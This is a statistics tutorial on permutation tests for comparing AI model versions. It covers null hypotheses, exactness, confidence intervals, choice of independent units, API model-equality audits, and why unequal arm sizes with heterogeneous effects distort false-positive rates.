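# Permutation tests for comparing two AI model versions when effects vary

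## Permutation tests and the hypotheses they can test

A permutation test compares two groups by reshuffling the group labels. The analyst computes a statistic, such as the difference in means, then reassigns the labels in every possible way and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the original. If this happens rarely, chance is a poor explanation of the difference. The method does not assume that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. This makes it attractive for comparing two versions of an AI model, where the outcomes are often ratings, pass-or-fail results or completion times.

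Ronald Fisher presented the idea behind permutation tests in 1935 through a small tea-tasting experiment, which *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) describes. A colleague claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four with milk first and four with tea first, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who cannot taste the difference has a 1/70 chance, or about 1.4%, of picking the right four.

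Fisher's test checks whether the labels matter at all, but a company choosing between two model versions usually wants to know whether the new one is better on average. Suppose 1,000 people use its chatbot, and each of them would rate the old version 5 out of 10. Half would give the new version a 7 and the other half a 3. The labels matter because every user's rating changes, but the average stays at 5, so neither version is better on average.

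### Three meanings of "no difference"

Statisticians describe such cases with potential outcomes, a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on agricultural experiments in 1923. Take a set of N units, where a unit is whatever receives a version or gets a score under both: a user, a prompt, a family of tasks. Unit i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) under the new version and Yᵢ(0) under the old. Its individual effect is the difference between them, and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects:

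τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0),  τ = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N) / N.

The notation assumes that one user's version does not affect another user's outcome. In a live A/B test, each user receives only one of the two versions, so the analyst sees only one of that user's potential outcomes and cannot observe the individual effect. If versions are assigned at random, however, the difference in mean outcomes between the two arms (the groups that receive each version) is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, τ.

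"No difference" can now mean three things. The table compares them using the chatbot example and a variant in which 500 users' ratings rise from 4 to 6 and the other 500 fall from 6 to 4.

| Null hypothesis | What it asserts | Everyone at 5, then half at 7 and half at 3 | Half go from 4 to 6, half from 6 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp null | τᵢ = 0 for every unit | False | False |
| Equal-distribution null | Outcomes have the same distribution under both versions | False | True |
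| Average null | τ = 0 | True | True |

The sharp null implies the equal-distribution null, because if no unit's outcome changes, the distribution of outcomes doesn't change either. The equal-distribution null implies the average null, because identical distributions have identical means. The reverse implications do not hold, as the two examples show. All three hypotheses coincide in the special case where the effect is the same for every unit, because an average effect of zero then means zero effect for each unit, a point Ding (2014) makes in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*.

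A test of the average null can reject when a permutation test of the sharp null does not, even though the sharp null must be false whenever the average null is. This is the "paradox" in Ding's title. Ding fixed the potential outcomes of 100 units, with a positive average effect, and reassigned them 1,000 times to two arms of 50. Neyman's large-sample test of the average null rejected in 512 assignments, and the permutation test rejected in 497 of those and no others. The permutation test pools both arms before reshuffling, so a real difference between their means increases the spread of the pooled data and makes the observed difference look slightly less unusual. A permutation test that fails to reject is therefore weak evidence that the new version affected nobody.

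### The test, step by step

Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, lay out the procedure in four steps. For two versions and the sharp null they come to this:

1. Compute the test statistic T from the real data, for example the mean under the new version minus the mean under the old.
2. Fill in each unit's missing potential outcome. Under the sharp null it equals the outcome the analyst observed.
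3. Reassign the version labels, keeping the sizes of the arms, and recompute the statistic. Repeat for every possible relabelling.
4. Report as the p-value the share of relabellings whose statistic is at least as large as T.

Suppose three users of the new version give scores of 7, 8 and 9, and three users of the old version give 4, 5 and 6. The means are 8 and 5, so T = 3. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores carry the "new" label, and they produce these differences:

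| Difference in means | Number of relabellings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 1 |
| 1.67 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.33 | 3 |
| −0.33 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 |
| −1.67 | 2 |
| −2.33 | 1 |
| −3 | 1 |

Only the original labelling reaches 3, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A two-sided test also counts the relabelling that gives −3, so its p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. These are the smallest p-values possible with three users per arm, however large the gap between the versions.

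Full enumeration soon becomes impossible. Ten units split into equal arms in 252 ways, and 100 units in about 10²⁹, as Luo, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) note in *Leveraging the Fisher randomization test using confidence distributions*. The analyst then draws B relabellings at random, counts the number b that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, and computes

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

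The 1 added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the original labelling, which belongs in the list with the others. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives an equivalent method, which includes the original labelling among the draws and takes the p-value as the proportion of draws with a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one.

Many programs have used b/B instead, which is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from full enumeration but still rejects too often. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed that, for simulated draws of a statistic without ties, its false-positive rate at level α is (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. At a 5% level, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, with 20 draws and 5.1% with 1,000. The smaller excess hardly matters for one test but matters a good deal across thousands. In Phipson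 and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 reshuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene differed between the groups, and those p-values would remain zero after any correction for multiple testing. An analyst who tests a model change separately on thousands of kinds of prompt runs the same risk. Adding one to both b and B keeps the false-positive rate at or below α for any number of draws, as Lehmann and Romano (2022) state in *Permutation and Randomization Tests*, though more draws bring the p-value closer to the one from full enumeration.

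### Why the test is exact, and where the argument breaks

A permutation test of the sharp null is exact, meaning that it has the stated false-positive rate at any sample size. Under the sharp null, the six users above would have given 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 whichever version they had received. Random assignment picks three of them for the new version, and each of the 20 possible choices has probability 1/20. Every choice gives the same six scores, and so the same list of 20 possible differences. The observed difference is therefore a random draw from that list, with a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest.

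The general proof, which Ritzwoller and colleagues credit to Wassily Hoeffding's 1952 work, applies to any statistic. Let M be the number of relabellings and α the level of the test. All M relabelled copies of a data set share the same list of statistics and so the same cut-off, which means the test rejects on at most Mα of them. If the null hypothesis makes every relabelled copy as probable as the original, each copy has the same probability of rejection. These M equal probabilities sum to at most Mα, so each is at most α. The probability can be below α when there are ties or when Mα is not a whole number, and a random tie-break makes it exactly α.

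Under the average null, the claim that relabelled copies are as probable as the original can fail. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Six units have these potential outcomes:

| Units | Old version | New version | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
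| 3 and 4 | 0 | ½ | +½ |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | ½ | −½ |

The individual effects add up to zero, so the average null is true. Suppose units 4, 5 and 6 are randomly assigned to the new version. The outcomes are then ½, ½, ½ in the new arm and 0, 0, 0 in the old one. No other relabelling of these six numbers gives so large a difference, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20 and the test rejects at the 5% level. The test also rejects if units 3, 5 and 6 get the new version, but not under any other assignment. Its false-positive rate is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%, rather than the nominal 5%.

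The error occurs at step 2, where the analyst copied unit 5's observed score of ½ into the column for the old version. Unit 5 would have scored 1 under the old version, so every relabelling that moves it into the old arm uses the wrong score, and the list of 20 differences is not the one these six units would produce. When effects are heterogeneous (they differ from unit to unit), the filled-in values are wrong for every unit whose own effect is not zero.

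Sudijono and colleagues prove that the ordinary permutation test of the difference in means still controls its false-positive rate under the average null, at any sample size, when outcomes are pass or fail and the arms are of equal size. Suppose a user's task succeeds only under the new version. This user adds a success to the new arm if assigned there and a failure to the old arm otherwise. Both assignments move the estimated difference by the same amount in favour of the new version, so this user's assignment adds no noise to the real experiment. Reshuffling does add noise, because it moves the recorded outcome between arms as if the version had no effect on it. The reshuffled differences therefore spread out more than the real ones, which makes the test conservative. They also prove a similar result, with a slightly modified statistic, for experiments that assign each user by a fair coin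 flip. For arms of unequal size the guarantee is weaker, and the analyst has to double the one-sided p-value. These results do not cover ratings or partial credit, as in the six-unit example.

### Random assignment and exchangeable observations

The proof requires all relabellings to be equally likely, which an analyst can justify in two ways. The first is random assignment, as in Fisher's tea test. The experimenter shuffled the cups, so the probabilities are known without any assumptions about where the cups or the colleague came from. In an A/B test, this argument holds for any collection of users, and the permutation test then tests the sharp null.

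The other justification treats the observations as exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Two independent random samples from one population have this property. Wu and Ding associate this formulation with E. J. G. Pitman's 1937 work, and its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal (the equal-distribution null). If the 1,000 chatbot users are a random sample from a very large user base, the test is exact in the variant where ratings of 4 and 6 trade places, even though every user's rating changes.

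The two names are only rough labels. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, point out that Fisher himself used the sampling argument in 1936, in a thought experiment on the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen, whose nationalities were not randomly assigned. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, count Pitman among the early writers who worked with potential outcomes.

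Zhang and Zhao show why this distinction matters in practice with a hospital trial in Melbourne. Six wards lost their weekend physiotherapy and similar services one after another, in a random order, and the outcome was how long patients stayed. Reshuffling the order of the wards, which was the only thing randomized, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.083 for the raw difference in (log) length of stay. Reshuffling the patients' months of admission instead gave a p-value that rounds to 0.0000. But stays were growing longer during the trial anyway, so the months were not exchangeable. A developer who compares this month's logs under a new model with last month's logs under the old one has no random assignment to rely on. Any drift in who uses the product, or for what, can produce a small p-value by itself.

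### From a series of tests to a confidence interval

To get a range of plausible effects, which a p-value does not provide, the analyst repeats the permutation test for many values of a constant c. Each time, the hypothesis is that the new version adds exactly c to every unit's outcome. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Hypothesis Testing* explains that if the hypothesis is right, subtracting c from each outcome in the new arm makes the two arms comparable, so the usual reshuffling applies. The values of c that the test does not reject form the confidence interval. Luo and colleagues trace the method to Pitman's 1937 work and caution that permutation p-values move in steps, so an interval built carelessly can miss the intended coverage, and that some test statistics do not yield an interval.

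Subtracting a constant c from the new scores 7, 8 and 9 leaves all three above the old scores 4, 5 and 6 if c is less than 1, and puts all three below if c is more than 5. The two-sided p-value is 0.10 in both cases and larger for every c from 1 to 5. The 90% confidence interval is therefore 1 to 5, around an estimate of 3. A 95% interval would contain every number, because the two-sided p-value never falls below 0.10.

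This construction assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, and *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* (2017) acknowledges that critics have objected to this assumption. An analyst could in principle assume any other complete list of individual effects, but rarely has one to propose. According to *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020), intervals built from a suitable studentised statistic (a difference divided by a standard error that the analyst recomputes after every reshuffle) have exact coverage if the effect is constant and correct coverage in large samples if it varies. Intervals built from the plain difference in means have only the first guarantee.

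The plain interval leaves out the true average effect exactly when the test rejects that value, so it misses the true average as often as the test falsely rejects it. If varying effects raise that rate from 5% to 25%, an interval labelled 95% contains the true average only 75% of the time. Statisticians call this undercoverage. In the six-unit example, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval lies above the true average of zero in 2 of the 20 assignments, so the interval contains the true average 90% of the time.

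The same problem arises when the new version really is better on average. Suppose the true average gain is 0.4 points, with some users gaining 2 and others losing 1. After subtracting 0.4 from every score in the new arm, the individual effects average zero but still differ from user to user, so the average null holds but the sharp null does not. A large sample does not necessarily help. When the arms differ in both size and outcome variance, the false-positive rate can stay above 5% however many users take part.

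## Deciding what to compare and which units are independent

Before running a test, an analyst must decide what question it should answer, which prompts or users the answer should cover, how much weight to give each type of task, and which observations are independent. The same data can favour the new version, the old one or neither, depending on these choices.

### Any change, a change in the average, or harm to a group

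Suppose engineers move a chatbot to new servers and expect no effect on any user. Any difference would be a fault, so the sharp null is the right hypothesis, and the ordinary permutation test is exact for it. A decision to launch a new version usually depends on the average effect instead. If the company also worries about one group, such as users who write in Welsh, it needs a separate test for that group, because a good average can hide harm to them.

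The equal-distribution null suits a customer who pays for a named model through an API (an interface that returns the model's answers over the internet) and suspects that the provider has altered it. Providers can cut costs by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for such changes. The customer puts the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character or token (a word or word fragment). The statistic is

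D = (average matches within the trusted set) + (average matches within the API set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets).

If two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at 15, D is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. If both sources serve the same model, D should be close to zero. A permutation test on D gives a p-value. Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh answers from the trusted model instead of reshuffling, but they found the same trends when they did reshuffle.

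In simulations with 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one provider, and flagged 11. The result could depend on the prompts. One provider's Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on coding problems and on general instructions.

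A rejection does not identify the cause of the difference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, applied the same test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. For Gemini-2.5-flash, it rejected equality at all three resellers on two sets of harmful requests. But a separate fingerprinting method, which infers a model's identity from its answers, matched the claimed model every time. Passing the test also does not prove that a reseller serves the claimed model. When Zhang and colleagues substituted models themselves, the test missed 18.67% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the cases without one.

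Matching characters is a crude way to compare answers, since two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) instead converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method measures how similar the answers are within the original set and between the two sets, then reshuffles the answers to get a p-value. When the paper compared several other models with GPT-4, only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly. The rest were also different models from GPT-4, so the test failed to detect real differences between models. It might have detected them with more answers, unless the models' answers really were similar in meaning.

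Some APIs also report log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several possible next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and ran a permutation test on the average log-probabilities. They tried this on 290 altered copies of five models, some barely changed. The test scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, compared with 0.670 for the test of Gao and colleagues. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. But their p-value formula is b/B, so it needs the added 1 described earlier. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, using a fixed threshold rather than a p-value.

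A test this sensitive can detect changes that don't matter. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. A trivial rewording moved the share of "yes" answers from 0.870 to 0.948. With enough answers, any test of equality will reject equality between the two wordings. They propose testing whether the new share falls among those that equivalent wordings produce. Changes to the service can also shift the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines "no change" as unchanged model parameters, but also lists new system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and different hardware among the things that can alter outputs, and both can do so while the parameters stay the same.

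Allowing for harmless differences reduces a test's power. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from the fact that honest providers run the same model with different settings. The company recalibrated an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues so that all these settings would pass. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test had no power to detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model. The company's own method, which first adjusts for differences in settings, detected the main substitute in each of four set-ups with power between 0.33 and 1.00.

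### These prompts, or the prompts they stand for

Suppose version A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and version B answers 52, and each version gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. On these 100 questions, B is better by two, with no uncertainty. But Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that B is not reliably better, because another 100 questions of the same kind could easily favour A.

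*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to *New Report*, in which the US standards agency NIST summarizes this work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

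The gap can be large when effects vary. For example, the new version might score 0.2 higher on half of 200 prompts and 0.2 lower on the other half. Each observed difference also includes response noise (random variation between answers to the same prompt) with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Conclusion about | Standard deviation of one difference | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 prompts | 0.1 (response noise only) | 0.1 / √200 ≈ 0.007 |
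| New prompts of the same kind | √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.224 | 0.224 / √200 ≈ 0.016 |

A sign-flip test reverses the sign of each difference at random, so the spread of the resulting means depends on the average squared difference, 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. In both cases that spread is √(0.05/200), or about 0.016. This is right for new prompts, which are equally likely to gain or lose, but too large for the fixed set, where exactly half the prompts gain every time.

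The sign-flip test therefore rejects far less than 5% of the time for the fixed set when the average effect is zero, but it misses real improvements. Suppose the effects are +0.22 and −0.18, so the true average gain on these prompts is 0.02. A two-sided 5% test with the smaller standard error would detect this gain about 81% of the time, compared with about 6% for the sign-flip test.

To use the smaller standard error, the analyst needs several answers from each version to each prompt. With only one answer from each, the 200 differences have a spread of about 0.22, and the analyst can't tell how much of it is response noise. In practice, the gap between the two standard errors may be smaller than in this example. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that response noise usually exceeded the variation between questions. When noise is the larger of the two and each version answers each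 question once, the larger standard error is at most about 1.4 times the smaller one.

Live A/B tests raise the same issue, as Ding, Li and Miratrix (2017), in *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference*, explain. Let n be the number of users and V the variance of their individual effects. On average over samples of users,

variance for these users = variance for the wider population − V/n.

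In the prompt example, the same rule gives 0.00025 − 0.04/200 = 0.00005, whose square root is 0.007. But analysts can't observe individual effects in a live test, so V is unknown. They usually leave out the term containing V, which gives a standard error that is correct for the wider population and, if anything, too large for the users in the test.

The wider conclusion also requires assuming that the prompts or users resemble a random sample of the ones that matter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats questions as draws from an unseen "super-population", but Ding and colleagues say this kind of sampling assumption is typically untenable. A larger standard error does not correct the mismatch if a company tests on coding puzzles but its customers mostly want help with emails. The fixed set is the better target when the prompts themselves are what matters, as in Wang's example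 of a driving theory test whose questions are public.

### How much each type of task counts

An average effect also depends on the mix of tasks. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and compares them on three real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon minus Dreadnought (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | +2.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | −3.1 |
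| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | −2.7 |

Galleon leads by about 0.7 points if every question counts equally, but trails by 1.1 if every benchmark counts equally. What customers do may not resemble either mix. Galleon leads only when MATH makes up more than about 54% of the mix, assuming the other two benchmarks split the remaining weight equally.

The sharp null does not depend on the weights, because effects that are all zero average to zero under any mix. But the average null in this example could be true for one mix and false for another. The analyst should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results, ideally from records of how people use the product, and build them into the test statistic.

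Weights also affect precision. If we treat the benchmarks as independent and use Miller's standard errors for the three differences, the standard error is about 0.7 for the lead of 0.7 and about 0.9 for the deficit of 1.1. Neither average is clearly different from zero. Equal weights give the 164 programming questions a third of the total, so their noise affects the average much more.

In a live test, the analyst has to choose between averaging over users and averaging over conversations. A user with 100 conversations counts the same as any other user in the first average, but 100 times as much as a user with one conversation in the second. A version that helps heavy users and annoys everyone else could therefore win when averaged over conversations but lose when averaged over users.

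### The independent unit

The independent unit is whatever the experimenter assigned at random or drew separately from the population. If a company assigns versions by user, the unit is the user, however many conversations each one has. Suppose ten users have 20 conversations each, and five users get each version. Only 252 assignments are possible. Reshuffling the 200 conversations individually gives about 10⁵⁹ relabellings, and nearly all of them split a user's conversations between the two versions, which the experiment could not have done. In the real experiment, a user who gives everything low ratings lowers 20 scores for the same version. Reshuffling individual conversations spreads those scores across both versions, so the reshuffled differences vary too little and the test rejects too often.

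Questions in a benchmark can also come in groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller treats the passages and the problems as the independent units. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number of questions about separate passages. The same concern applies to prompts built from one template.

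The right unit also depends on which prompts the conclusion should cover. Suppose an analyst writes 20 prompts from each of ten templates and collects five answers per prompt from each version. If the conclusion is only about these 200 prompts, the individual answers are the independent units. If it should extend to new prompts from the same templates, the unit is the prompt, and the analyst averages each version's five answers to a prompt before testing. If it should extend to new templates, the unit is the template, which leaves ten observations. With only five templates, a sign-flip test would have 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, so its smallest two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or 0.0625, and it could never reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

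Some statistics compare pairs of answers using similarity scores. Two scores that involve the same answer are correlated, so reshuffling the scores themselves would be a mistake. Rauba and colleagues instead reshuffle the answers and then recompute the scores.

The table matches each design to a test. In every row, the analyst reshuffles the independent unit as a whole.

| Design | Independent unit | Test for any change | Test for a change in the average |
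|---|---|---|---|
| Separate users in a live A/B test | User | Reshuffle users between the arms | Reshuffle users between the arms, using a studentised difference in means |
| Shared prompts, conclusion about new prompts | Prompt | Swap the two versions' results within each prompt | Sign-flip test on each prompt's mean difference |
| Shared prompts, conclusion about these prompts only | Answer | Reshuffle answers between versions, separately for each prompt | Compare the mean difference with a standard error from repeated answers |
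| Grouped data, versions assigned by group | Cluster, such as a customer's whole team | Reshuffle whole clusters between the arms | Reshuffle whole clusters, using a standard error computed from cluster totals |
| Grouped data, both versions on every prompt | Cluster, such as a template or passage | Swap the versions for a whole cluster at once | Sign-flip test that reverses all of a cluster's differences together |

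## Why the ordinary permutation test fails in live A/B tests

If a new version affects some users more than others, outcomes may vary more or less than under the old version. When the arms of a live A/B test also differ in size, the ordinary permutation test of the difference in means can reject the null hypothesis of zero average effect far too often or almost never when that hypothesis is true.

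### How varying effects change the variance

A user's outcome under the new version equals the outcome under the old one plus the individual effect. The variance of a sum therefore gives

Var(new) = Var(old) + Var(effect) + 2 Cov(old, effect).

The covariance is positive if users who already had high scores tend to gain more than others, and negative if they tend to gain less. The table shows four possible changes when scores under the old version have a variance of 1.

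| What the new version does | Var(effect) | 2 Cov(old, effect) | Var(new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds half a point to every score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Raises half the scores by 1.73 and lowers the rest by 1.73, regardless of the old score | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Moves every score halfway towards the average | 0.25 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Turns ratings of 4 into 6 and ratings of 6 into 4 | 4 | −4 | 1 |

Unequal variances therefore show that effects differ between users, but effects can also differ when the variances are equal. In a live test, the analyst can estimate Var(old) and Var(new) from the two arms, but estimating the other two terms would require observing both outcomes for the same user.

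### Why reshuffling gives the wrong variance

Suppose the N users in a test are a random sample from a much larger user base, in which the average effect is zero. A share p of them gets the new version. Let s_new² and s_old² be the variances of outcomes under the two versions. The mean of n independent outcomes has variance s²/n, so the difference in means has variance s_new²/(pN) + s_old²/((1 − p)N). Multiplying by N removes the sample size:

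true variance (scaled) = s_new²/p + s_old²/(1 − p).

Reshuffling mixes the two sets of outcomes. Afterwards, each arm contains roughly a share p of outcomes from the new version and 1 − p from the old one. The two means are equal, so the variance of this mixture is p s_new² + (1 − p) s_old², and it applies to both arms. The scaled variance of the reshuffled difference is therefore

[p s_new² + (1 − p) s_old²] × [1/p + 1/(1 − p)] = s_new²/(1 − p) + s_old²/p.

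This formula contains the same two variances, but it divides each by the other arm's share of users. Subtracting the true variance gives the size of the error:

reshuffled − true = (s_new² − s_old²) × (2p − 1) / (p(1 − p)).

The error is zero only if the arms are the same size (p = ½) or have equal variances. If the smaller arm has the larger variance, the reshuffled differences vary too little and the test rejects too often; it rejects too rarely if the larger arm has the larger variance. The sample size N does not appear in the formula, so recruiting more users at the same split does not reduce the error.

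Joseph Romano showed in 1990 that the test for means has this weakness. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*, extended this result to many other statistics. The main step is to show that reshuffled data behave approximately like N independent draws from the mixture. The match is only approximate because a real test has exactly pN outcomes from the new version, while that number varies in a random sample from the mixture. But Chung and Romano show how to build a mixture sample that differs from the real data in, on average, at most a fraction 1/√N of the observations, which is 1% for 10,000 users.

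### A 10% rollout

Companies often give a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users get it, the average effect is zero, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 under the new version and 1 under the old. The variance of all the scores pooled together is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3.

| | Real experiment | After reshuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the new arm | 4/1,000 = 0.0040 | 1.3/1,000 = 0.0013 |
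| Variance from the old arm | 1/9,000 ≈ 0.0001 | 1.3/9,000 ≈ 0.0001 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.064 | 0.038 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 users of the new version, whose scores vary a lot. Reshuffling replaces about 900 of them with users of the old version, whose scores vary less.

A two-sided 5% test rejects when the difference is more than 1.96 × 0.038, or about 0.074, from zero. That is only 1.16 true standard errors, so chance alone produces a difference this large about 25% of the time. The corresponding 95% confidence interval is too narrow for the same reason. Subtracting a constant from every score in the new arm doesn't change that arm's variance, so the interval extends about 0.07 either side of the estimate instead of about 0.13. It contains the true average effect about 75% of the time.

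Suppose the new version moves every score halfway towards the average, which reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 1. When there is no average gain, the test then rejects only about 0.1% of the time, but it also misses real improvements. With 10,000 users and a true average gain of 0.1 points, it would detect the gain about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for a test that used the correct standard error.

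The split between the arms matters a great deal. In the next table, the standard deviations stay at 2 for the new version and 1 for the old.

| Share of users on the new version | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|
| 1% | 32% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 75% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

The same product change can therefore produce too many false alarms early in a gradual rollout and almost none near the end.

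The sharp null is false in all these examples, so rejecting it is never a mistake. This is a weak defense of the ordinary test, because the difference in means is a poor way to detect varying effects. In the last row it misses them 99.9% of the time. Chung and Romano make a related point about the equal-distribution null: the statistic is not designed to detect differences between distributions with equal means. They also warn that analysts may read a rejection as evidence of unequal means when it was caused by a combination of unequal variances and unequal arm sizes.

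Arms of equal size avoid the problem in large samples. *Don't Drop the Singletons* (2026), a paper on paired experiments where some units lose their partners, relies on this. It assumes that the leftover units are split equally between the two arms, so that reshuffling gives the right variance when the average effect is zero.

An analyst with a 10% rollout could create equal arms by comparing the 1,000 new users with a random 1,000 of the 9,000 old ones. Discarding the other 8,000 increases the standard error by only about 10%, from 0.064 to 0.071, when the new version has the larger spread. When the old version has the larger spread, the standard error nearly doubles, from 0.038 to 0.071. The studentised test in the next section keeps all the users.

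### Choosing the worse version

A false positive can also favour the worse version. In the 10% rollout with the more variable new version, about 12% of tests would show the new version as significantly better and another 12% would show it as significantly worse, although the averages are equal. These rates change only gradually as the true average difference moves away from zero, so if the new version is very slightly worse, nearly 12% of tests will still show it as significantly better.

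Chung and Romano call this a type 3 or directional error, and consider it more alarming than an ordinary false positive. Suppose the new version lowers the average score by 0.02 points. With 10,000 users, the ordinary test would declare it significantly better about 7% of the time, compared with about 1.2% for a test with the correct standard error. A larger sample makes this mistake rarer for a loss of 0.02, but it remains a risk for smaller losses.

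### Yes-or-no outcomes

The test remains exact when each sampled user contributes one independent yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a task succeeded. The mean of such an outcome is the share m of users who succeed, and it determines the whole distribution, including the variance m(1 − m). Two versions with equal means therefore have equal distributions. The average null and the equal-distribution null are then the same hypothesis, so the usual exactness proof applies for any split between the arms.

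Individual effects can still vary. Suppose the new version fixes the task for 10% of users and breaks it for another 10%. The effects are +1, −1 or 0, with an average of zero and a variance of 0.2. Only users who succeeded under the old version can have an effect of −1, so the covariance between the old outcome and the effect is −0.1. Twice this covariance is −0.2, which cancels the variance of the effects.

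The exception does not apply when each user has several outcomes. Suppose each user attempts ten tasks and the analyst records the share completed. Every user completes five tasks with the old version, while with the new one half the users complete all ten and the other half complete none. The average success rate is 50% for both versions, but the variance across users rises from 0 to 0.25. Treating each task as a separate yes-or-no outcome does not fix this, because outcomes from the same user are not independent.

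Even when the permutation test of "no difference" is exact, the confidence interval built from it can be too narrow, because the interval requires tests of effects other than zero. Suppose 90% of users succeed under the old version and 70% under the new one, so the variances are 0.09 and 0.21. To test the true effect of −0.2, the analyst adds 0.2 to every outcome in the new arm, which makes the means equal but leaves the variances different. In a large test that gives 10% of users the new version, the ordinary 95% interval would contain the true effect only about 84% of the time.

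### When the users are fixed

So far the users have been a random sample from a larger population. If the conclusion is only about the users in the test, their potential outcomes are fixed numbers and the only source of chance is the assignment of versions. Neyman derived the variance of the difference in means for this case in 1923:

variance = S_new²/N_new + S_old²/N_old − S_τ²/N.

N_new and N_old are the sizes of the arms. S_new² and S_old² are the variances of the potential outcomes under each version across all N users, including those who did not receive that version. S_τ² is the variance of the individual effects, so the last term is V/n from the previous section.

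Neyman's test of the average null leaves out this unknown term and divides the difference by a standard error computed from the sample variances in the two arms. Ding notes that this makes the test conservative unless the effect is the same for every user.

The ordinary permutation test still gives too many false positives when the subtracted term is included. In the 10% rollout with the more variable new version, if the individual effects are unrelated to the old scores, their variance is 3, and treating the users as fixed lowers the false-positive rate from about 25% to 23%. For other relationships between the old and new scores, the rate is between about 19% and 24%.

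Ding and Dasgupta (2018), in *A randomization-based perspective on analysis of variance*, prove the general result for fixed users. In large samples, the test's behaviour depends on the ratio

C = (Neyman's true variance) / (S_new²/N_old + S_old²/N_new).

The denominator again divides each variance by the size of the wrong arm. The test rejects too often if C is above 1 and too rarely if it is below 1. In the example, C is about 2.6. Wu and Ding reach the same conclusion for experiments that vary several factors at once, and they recommend studentising the statistic.

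When the two arms are the same size, the denominator of C equals Neyman's variance without the subtracted term, so C is at most 1 and the test is conservative in large samples. For standard deviations of 2 and 1 and an effect variance of 3, it rejects a true average null about 1.9% of the time. The test is not always conservative in small experiments, as the six-unit example in the first section shows.

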